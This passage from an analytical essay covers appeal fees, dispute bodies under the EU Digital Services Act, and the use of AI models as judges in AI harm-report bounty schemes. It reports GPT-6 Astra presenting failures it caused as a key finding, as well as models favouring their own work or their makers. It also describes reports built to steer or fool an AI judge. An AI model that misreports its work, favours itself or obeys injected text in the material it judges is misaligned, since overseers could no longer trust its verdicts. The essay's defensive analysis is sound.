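|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6% | 20% |
| $100 | 10% | 36% |
| $400 | 29% | 73% |
| $1,000 | 51% | 89% |

These figures assume that reporters treat the rejection as evidence. Many will be too confident and lose money, as with submission deposits.

The right deposit depends on what a correction is worth. Shavell (2010) explains that an appeal isn't worth hearing if the chance of reversal times the benefit is less than the cost of the hearing. If a hearing costs $100 and a correction is worth $1,000 to the scheme, it should hear appeals with at least a 10% chance of reversal, and a $100 deposit produces that threshold. For a jailbreak that helps people build biological weapons, a correction could easily be worth $100,000, and the threshold falls to 0.1%. Appeals about such reports should be free,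 perhaps with a quick first look to remove the hopeless ones.

The sorting also fails if the second reviewer shares the first one's bias. If both work for the developer and follow the same unclear guidelines, the second might repeat 90% of the first one's mistakes. A wrongly rejected reporter then has a 10% chance of winning, and any deposit above $100 deters even people who are certain they are right. If the second reviewer is instead biased toward reporters and accepts 30% of invalid reports, the deposit has to exceed $414 to deter people whose reports are invalid.

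A wrongly rejected reporter gains $710 on average by appealing with a $400 deposit, but a poor reporter with $200 in the bank can't pay it. Others, like the pharmacist, may have no bounty to win. If the fix is worth $20 to her and an appeal takes $50 worth of her time, she won't appeal even with no fee. Shavell's formula calls for a subsidy in such cases. A payment to everyone who appeals would have to be between $34 and $49.60, which is too narrow a range to hit in practice. If the scheme pays only people who win, any amount between about $43 and $2,480 works. Reimbursing successful appellants for their time is therefore much safer than paying everyone who appeals.

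### What bounty platforms charge

Blockchain bounty platforms have tried several ways of charging for appeals, including in reputation points.

| Scheme | Charge | If the appeal succeeds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena bounties, older rules | $400 from the reporter, or $1,000 from the company if it missed its deadline | Reporter gets the $400 back and the company pays it | A judge that Code4rena picks |
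| Code4rena final appeal, older rules | $1,200 from whoever objects | Company pays if the reporter appealed and won | Three judges |
| Cantina contests | $100 from future earnings, for invalid appeals only | No charge | Cantina |
| Sherlock contests | A fixed amount of the researcher's signal score | No refund | The same lead judge |
| Sherlock bounties | $1,000 from either side, then about $15,000 | No refund mentioned | A seven-member committee, then UMA's token holders |

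Code4rena's older rules charged the company $1,000, but only if it hadn't answered a report within seven days. That was a good rule because it made ignoring reporters expensive. The reporter's $400 deposit was reasonable for large bounties but steep for small ones. Appealing for a $10,000 bounty was worthwhile with a 4% chance of winning, but appealing for a $250 award would have required a 63% chance.

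Code4rena's later rules don't specify a fee for appeals, but the company that rejected the report must give permission before a judge can hear the appeal. This is worse than a high fee because the company can block the appeals it expects to lose and allow the ones it expects to win, which is the opposite of what Shavell's fee achieves.

Cantina deducts its $100 penalty for invalid appeals from future contest earnings, so reporters don't need money in advance. In *How does competition escalation work?*, a Cantina help page from August, Rao says only that invalid appeals "can be" fined. The penalty has little effect on people who don't expect to earn from Cantina again. For someone who thinks they have a 30% chance of doing so, the expected penalty is $30.

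In its contests, Sherlock charged in reputation. Sherlock's *Discussion* explains that the cost removes the incentive to appeal freely, but researchers lose the signal even if they are right. Someone who corrects a mistake in another person's report therefore pays to do the scheme a favor. The lead judge also heard appeals against their own decisions. (Sherlock now lists these contests as deprecated.)

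For ordinary bounties, Sherlock's *Dispute Resolution* acknowledges that a further appeal is necessary because a Sherlock employee makes the first ruling and Sherlock earns money only if the company pays for the bug. The last appeal goes to the same token vote that caused trouble at Polymarket. If the $15,000 fee for that appeal isn't refundable, a reporter with an even chance of winning should pay it only when more than $30,000 is at stake.

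### Fresh reviewers and written reasons

*Supreme Court decisions fall 2023* (2023), by a panel of Code4rena's judges, proposed a more careful design for its contests. A reporter would pay $500 to appeal to three judges other than the original one, and two votes would be enough to reverse the decision. If all three voted to reverse it, the original judge would pay a $300 court fee out of their earnings. If the appeal failed, the reporter would lose the $500, with $300 going to the three appeal judges and $200 to the original judge.

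If its members had the careful reviewer's error rates and made mistakes independently, such a panel would overturn 90% of wrong rejections, compared with 80% for a single reviewer. It would overturn only about 0.1% of correct rejections. A judge who wrongly rejected a report would lose about $133 on average if the reporter appealed. But a judge who was right would gain almost $200 from each appeal, and the panel noted that judges could profit from people abusing the process. A judge could even encourage hopeless appeals by explaining correct rejections badly. Paying the $200 to someone else would remove that incentive.

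Any appeal fee works better when reviewers give good written reasons, because the reasons help people who lose a review judge their chances on appeal. If a reviewer writes that the dangerous dose didn't appear in one try, the pharmacist knows from her own transcripts that one try proves little and that an appeal is worth the money. If the reviewer writes that the dose is correct for the condition in her prompt, she may realize that she was wrong. The reasons should state the model version, the number of tries and the rule the reviewer applied.

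The 2023 proposal allowed no new evidence on appeal, while Cantina requires extra context or justification. Barring new evidence stops people from filing an incomplete report to be first and completing it only after a rejection. But newcomers often don't know what reviewers need until someone tells them, as Generative Red Team 2 showed. A scheme could accept new evidence but date the report from the day the evidence arrived, and not penalize the first reviewer for a reversal that depends on it.

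### Free appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as Prighter reproduces it, requires online platforms to give people at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. This covers people whose posts a platform removed and people whose notices it rejected. The platform must give reasons for its decision on the complaint and can't leave that decision entirely to software.

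Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body. They can choose any body that a national regulator has certified, and they can still go to court. According to Prighter's copy of the article, the rules on money and independence are:

- The service is free to users or costs a nominal fee. The body can charge the platform no more than its own costs.
- If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees and reimburses the user's reasonable expenses.
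- If the user loses, the user doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.
- The body must be financially independent of platforms and users, and its members' pay can't depend on the outcome.
- Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding.

Users risk only their time, so under Shavell's condition many people with weak cases will probably appeal. The DSA limits appeals in other ways. A platform can refuse to take part if a body has already settled a dispute about the same content on the same grounds, which helps against organized campaigns. The rule against people who often file clearly unfounded notices also covers complaints (Council of the EU, 2022).

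Users have often contested decisions with the platforms themselves but have rarely taken disputes to outside bodies. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge* (Stieffatre) reports that outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them.

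The number of cases has grown quickly since then. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Dublin-based body made 10,285 decisions, in 65 days on average. Users won 88% of them, but mostly because the platform never sent the disputed content. These "default decisions" made up 72% of the total. In the 2,907 cases where the body could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

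| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a reported post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |

Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes. Platforms sometimes told Appeals Centre Europe that they couldn't find the content. In October 2025, YouTube instead said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

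Platforms often don't act on appeals that users win. Three campaign groups took reports of hate speech to Appeals Centre Europe, which sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on their cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work at the Berlin dispute body User Rights, reports that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. When the advocacy group HateAid tested the system by reporting illegal content, platforms removed only about half of it, even after complaints and, in many cases, outside disputes. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) blames the dispute bodies and regulators as well as the platforms.

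An AI scheme would probably face the same lack of cooperation, because the developer holds the logs and the old model versions. It could copy the default rule but make it binding on the bounty, so that the reporter gets paid if the developer doesn't supply the evidence within 30 days. The scheme shouldn't list the flaw as confirmed, though, since nobody would have checked it.

### Do the dispute bodies gain by favoring users?

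Platforms pay the fees, but users choose which body gets the case. If one body sides with users 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, an informed user will pick the first, since both are free to the user. A body that wants more cases therefore has a reason to side with users more often. The cap on fees weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because more cases can still support a larger staff. Default decisions also take less time than full reviews, so a body paid the same for both would gain from issuing them.

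*DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), by the technology trade association CCIA Europe, points out that the law requires these bodies to have "necessary" expertise but doesn't define the term, so each national regulator could set a different standard. Since users can choose a body from any member state, a lenient regulator could affect platforms across the EU.

The main replies to the concern that appeals bodies favor users are that members' pay can't depend on outcomes, regulators can withdraw certification, and platforms can reject a bad decision. Results also vary too much between categories to reflect a simple habit of siding with users. When users complained that a platform had left misinformation up, Appeals Centre Europe agreed with them in only 31% of the cases it reviewed, and it rejected all 19 complaints about posts selling restricted goods. But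 a body could still be somewhat generous to users in every category. User Rights found the platform wrong in 72% of the cases it reviewed in substance, compared with 59% at Appeals Centre Europe. Nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the cases or the reviewers without giving both bodies the same cases.

A regulator could compare the bodies at little cost by sending each one a random sample of the others' cases, without the original verdicts, and publishing how often they disagreed. An AI scheme could avoid the problem by assigning cases to reviewers at random and paying the reviewers from a common fund, as in Gujarat.

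The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has the opposite arrangement. Meta created and funded it, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. The Board picks a few important cases, so it has no reason to attract more of them, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts. But most people who appeal never get a ruling, and the Board depends on Meta's money, even though it comes through a trust. The two models aren't fully separate, since the same trust gave the grant that set up Appeals Centre Europe.

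### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

People choose which decisions to appeal, so these figures don't show that platforms get 59% or 30% of their decisions wrong. The table shows what happens to the careful reviewer's 941 rejections, ten of which were wrong, depending on who appeals.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ten wrongly rejected reporters | 10 | 8 | 80% |
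| Those ten and a tenth of the others | 103 | 10 | 10% |
| Everyone | 941 | 27 | 3% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. A much worse reviewer, who rejects 60% of valid reports, would make 30 wrong rejections. If only those 30 reporters appealed, the second reviewer would reverse 24 decisions, again a rate of 80%. A high reversal rate can therefore mean that the reviewer is bad or that the fee deters hopeless appeals. A low rate can mean that the reviewer is good, that hopeless appeals are free, or that the second reviewer protects the first.

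Selection affects the European figures. The three campaign groups account for roughly half of the reviewed disputes about posts that platforms left up. Appeals Centre Europe sided with one group in 84% of that group's cases and with another in 64%. These groups know the rules and choose their cases, so their success is weak evidence about the millions of posts nobody contested.

To measure overall error, a scheme has to have fresh reviewers check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. The sample may need to be large. If nobody appealed the 941 rejections and a perfect checker reviewed 100 of them at random, the checker would have a 32% chance of finding none of the ten mistakes. Even if the sample contained no mistakes, there could still be as many as 26 wrong rejections among the 941, a false rejection rate of 39%. The scheme can get a better estimate from the same budget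 by sampling reports of serious harm more heavily and adjusting for this in the estimate. Planted cases measure the false rejection rate more cheaply, but a random sample can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

### Appeals against wrong acceptances

Only the developer, which pays the bounty, has a reason to appeal when a reviewer wrongly accepts a report, but its appeals need a larger deposit than a reporter's. Reviewers in the example reject 20% of valid reports, so a developer that appealed a correct acceptance would have a 20% chance of getting its $1,000 back. A refundable deposit has to exceed $250 to make that unprofitable, compared with about $10 for a reporter appealing a correct rejection. If developers could appeal for free, they could challenge all 40 valid reports and overturn eight of them. The deposit should be higher still if the developer also wants to avoid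 embarrassment.

Other reporters can lose too, for example when they share a prize pot with somebody whose finding is false. CodeHawks, a platform for security contests, lets people challenge each other's submissions for 48 hours after judging. According to Cyfrin's *What are Appeals?*, challengers must have earned at least $200 in earlier contests, and at least a fifth of their own submissions must have been valid. Anyone can appeal a decision on their own work. This distinction is sensible because people who attack a rival's report have more reason to act in bad faith than people who defend their own.

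The users of an AI system have the least chance to object. Suppose a developer blocks correct answers about painkiller doses because of a false report. A hospital that relied on those answers would lose them without learning why. A record requirement like CodeHawks' would prevent the hospital from appealing, since it has never submitted a report. The developer could publish a short notice of each restriction it adds because of a report, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and let affected users appeal for free. If the alleged harm is severe, the restriction should stay in place until the second reviewer decides, because a wrong dose could kill a patient, whereas the hospital can look up the right one elsewhere.

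## AI models as reviewers

Appeals, second reviews and planted cases all take people's time, and many programs are already short of it. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes a workload of 20 to 40 security reports a week. Almost all are AI-written, and they usually come with three to five duplicates. At an hour per report, sorting them would take between half and all of a full-time job. Because models have made reports so easy to write, some security teams now use models to sort and judge them too.

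Reviewers can also no longer take good writing as a sign that somebody checked a report. Munoz-McDonald (2026), who leads triage at the bounty platform Immunefi, writes in *AI in Bug Reports* that language models make explanations clearer but also produce false positives and "overconfident nonsense".

### What a program can check without judgment

An automated reviewer can start by removing duplicate reports. Matching identical prompts takes no judgment. When the wording differs, the reviewer can mechanically test whether the fix for the first report also stops the second, although a broad filter could block two unrelated flaws and make them look like duplicates.

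The reviewer can then try to reproduce the evidence by sending new questions to a saved copy of the model and recording the answers. A program can do this hundreds of times, but a person or an AI model still has to decide which answers are harmful. Scoring them against a rubric is easiest when its questions are narrow. For example, a reviewer can check whether a dose exceeds the maximum mostly by looking it up in a medical reference, but needs judgment to decide whether a warning was strong enough.

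Finally, the program can pass uncertain cases to a person. It can identify them by checking whether several judges disagree, or whether one judge changes its verdict when the same answer is reworded, so it doesn't have to rely on a model's stated confidence.

### The Ethereum Foundation's field notes

*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team used many AI agents to search the blockchain's software for flaws. The agents found a crash that an attacker could trigger remotely. According to Unchained, the crash could take a validator, one of the computers that confirm transactions, offline until its operator restarted it. Most of the effort went into separating real bugs from ones that only looked real, rather than into finding candidates.

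A candidate vulnerability counts as a finding only if its report identifies a component an attacker can reach, the property that should hold, how that property might break, and what visible result would prove that it broke. The report must also include a self-contained demonstration that works when someone other than its author runs it against the real code, so a confident write-up is not enough.

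Even so, some false findings kept passing for the wrong reason. The table adds a likely equivalent for each in reports about AI behavior.

| False finding in Ethereum's software | Likely equivalent in an AI harm report |
|---|---|
| A crash that happens only in a debug build | A harmful answer from a test version without the product's safety filters |
| A demonstration that sets an internal value no real input could produce | A conversation history that no user of the product could create |
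| A formal proof that is true whatever the code does | An evaluator that flags every answer about overdoses, including correct warnings |

The team also asks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal setup, and how the attacker's cost compares with the damage. It checks every candidate against a list of known, fixed and rejected issues, because the agents otherwise keep rediscovering the same ones. Models can do some of this filtering. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a crash, then dismissed it because it required an unrealistic state. But at the Ethereum Foundation, a person makes the final decision.

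The agents often inflated a bug's severity to match a dramatic write-up. They were also bad at finding bugs caused by a sequence of steps that are each valid. AI judges may have similar trouble with a chatbot that leads someone toward harm over 40 messages, none of which looks alarming by itself.

A working demonstration can also mislead a reviewer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who reran the experiment with the same budget would probably have got the same result, so a reviewer should use its own test setup as well as the reporter's.

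Baxevanis doesn't publish acceptance rates, reasoning that they would reveal more about the target than about the method. The notes therefore describe practical experience rather than measured results, and the team was checking its own agents, which had no bounty to win. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that staff at the design company Figma labeled eight weeks of false alarms by hand, and the share of the AI system's warnings that were real rose from 15% to 80%. But on a test set of 66 real vulnerabilities, the tools together caught only 50 (75.8%).

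### How often model judges are right

The AI judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, labeled 500 outputs as safe or unsafe. People labeled the same outputs without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 90.8%. The judge mistakenly labeled 43 of the 314 safe outputs unsafe, apparently because of their topic, but only 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs safe. If a valid report is one that contains an unsafe output, the judge's false rejection rate (*a*) is 1.6% and its false acceptance rate (*b*) is 13.7%.

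A judge like this is a good first filter but a poor final reviewer. The table applies the judge's error rates to the illustrative scheme, in which 50 of 1,000 reports are valid and the careful human reviewer has *a* = 20% and *b* = 2%.

| Who reviews the 1,000 reports | Reports people read | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1,000 | 40 | 19 |
| Model only | 0 | 49 | 130 |
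| Model first, then a human on what it accepts | 179 | 39 | 3 |

At $100 per human review, the filter cuts the cost of human review from $100,000 to about $18,000. If the queue grows to 10,000 reports with the same 50 valid ones, people read about 1,400. These results optimistically assume that the model and the human make independent mistakes, and that reports written to win a bounty fool the judge no more often than the study's outputs did.

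Other studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. SARSteer's judge scored 0.81. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude judge scored 0.86 against one person who labeled 185 responses. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) took a majority vote among judges from five developers and got 0.78 on whether an output was harmful, close to the 0.84 among human raters. But in *CAREBench* (2026), which covers risks to children, an equally weighted panel of three models reached only 0.50.

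AI judges agree less reliably where harm is less obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' verdicts on answers to two groups of requests: 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects, and 300 for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Agreement on whether an answer was safe, corrected for chance with a measure similar to kappa, was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04 for the second, although pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 74% of the second group.

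Much of that disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the regulated-advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges rated most of them safe. The judges were applying different definitions of "unsafe", which a scheme could fix by writing its own. The pharmacist's report about painkiller doses is closer to regulated advice than to violence, so its rating would depend heavily on that definition.

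Wording also affected the verdicts. The researchers had a model rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, changing the tone and structure but not the substance. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts on these versions only 78% of the time. Some other judges gave matching verdicts at least 98% of the time, largely because they called nearly everything safe. Gemini also marked a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which also lacked one. In general, Gemini was better at identifying what an answer contained than what it left out.

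The study had no human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right. Its judges were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may well do better, but judgment remains a weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

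### When a model judges its own developer's flaws

A developer will want to use its own model as the judge because it is cheap to run and confidential reports never leave the company. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest when a model evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself or of a closely related model. The model may favor its own work even though it earns nothing from rejecting a report.

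Researchers call this self-preference, and it is easy to confuse with quality, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two with a trusted reference score:

self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − reference score for the same answer

Progress in AI may not stop models from favoring their own output when they review it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

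The bias isn't universal, however. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from the same family. CAREBench looked for the same effect in harm grading and found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with people, judged alone. So the evidence that models grade their own harmful answers too leniently is weaker than the evidence that they overrate their own work.

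Some models seem to excuse the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favorably than other models did, after allowing for how they treated other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one example, GPT-5.5 read a post about an OpenAI model inventing grades for applicants to medical residencies, replied that the evidence didn't support the post's title, and advised against any action aimed at OpenAI. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favorable to OpenAI, and GPT-5.5 may have had a point, but a reviewer of harm reports has to make this kind of decision.

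Even unintended bias in an AI reviewer can matter, because a single model applies it to every report, whereas fifty human reviewers will have different biases, some of which cancel out.

Testing a model reviewer only on work from other sources can miss its bias toward its own work. *Self-attribution bias* describes coding experiments in which a model ranked a bad example above a good one about 1% of the time when the code came from a fixed set produced by another source, and 11% of the time when the model had just written the code itself. A developer's judge could therefore score well on planted cases from other companies' models but be less accurate on reports about the developer's own models.

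The developer also chooses the judge, so it could test several on old reports, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did with advice answers, and keep the one that confirms the fewest flaws. An outside body should choose the judge and its instructions before the reports arrive.

### Reports written to persuade a model

A reporter who knows which model will review a report may be able to test drafts on the same model first, whereas human reviewers vary from day to day. Suppose the model accepts 13.7% of invalid reports and each rewording has an independent chance of acceptance. A reporter who privately tries ten versions of an invalid report then has a 77% chance of finding at least one that passes. Rewordings of one claim are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Limiting the number of submissions won't prevent this, because the reporter submits only the version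 that passed.

Some of this tuning may happen without dishonest intent. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. An honest reporter who asks such a model to improve a report could end up with one that is more persuasive rather than more accurate.

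AI reviewers may favor AI-written reports over those people write themselves. *AI Research Briefs* summarizes a 2025 study in which GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones in 87–88% of cases and AI-written scientific abstracts in 77%. GPT-4 is an old model, and some of the AI text may have been better. A scheme can avoid the risk by having the AI reviewer score only the recorded answers of the model being reported, and having a person read the reporter's argument.

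A report can also contain text that tells the AI judge what to decide. Rejecting every report with such text would exclude valid reports about hijacked AI agents, which have to include the instructions that hijacked them. It's safer to run the reporter's prompts in an isolated system, give the judge only the results and a fixed question, and have it treat the results as evidence rather than instructions. The judge shouldn't be able to pay a bounty or close a report by itself, so that a reporter who fools it gains at most a human review.

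### Safeguards and what they cost

Using AI judges from several developers makes self-preference and tuning harder, especially if the reported developer's models have no vote. Figma runs tools from two developers because they catch different bugs. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favored models that functioned like themselves, so judges from different developers may still share a bias. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also warn that adding judges doesn't guarantee reliability.

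Disagreement among AI judges is probably more useful than their majority vote. Shastry explains in *Trust No Single Witness* that Ethereum depends on several independently written programs, none of which anyone can declare correct, so the security team looks for bugs wherever the programs disagree. In Omni-SafetyBench, 11.6% of the votes on harmfulness were narrow splits. At that rate, sending only narrow splits to people would mean they read about 116 of every 1,000 reports, but it would miss any mistake that most of the judges shared.

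Another option is to disguise who wrote an answer. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, found that this can reduce self-preference, but some methods don't help. Disguising authorship is risky in harm reports because a small change to the wording could remove the harm.

Hiding the rubric makes it harder to tune reports to it, but reporters need to know what counts as valid. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition of harm, the standard of evidence and worked examples, and keep secret the judge's identity, its exact instructions and the fresh test questions. Whoever hears appeals should also see the secret parts, since a developer could otherwise hide an unfair rule in them. Every verdict reveals something about these parts, so the scheme should change them regularly and publish the old ones.

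People also need to check what the model rejects. In the filtering example, the model rejects about 821 reports, of which only about one is valid, so a random check of 100 rejected reports would have roughly a 10% chance of including it. If the model started rejecting 60% of valid reports, the same check would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Random samples can therefore catch a serious failure, but catching a slight decline requires planted cases. People should repeat both checks whenever the judge changes, and include plenty of cases about missing warnings and plenty in languages other than English.

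Anyone whose report a model rejects should be able to have a person review it. If a fifth of those 821 reporters asked, the extra reviews would cost about $16,400. That would nearly double the cost of human review, to about a third of the original $100,000. The reviewer shouldn't see the model's verdict before judging the report, and the request shouldn't carry the usual appeal fee, because no human has judged the report yet. If software starts filing these requests automatically, the scheme could limit each verified person to a few free ones a year. Reports of possible deaths or mass harm should go to a person whatever the model decides, since reading a hundred more of them would cost only $10,000.
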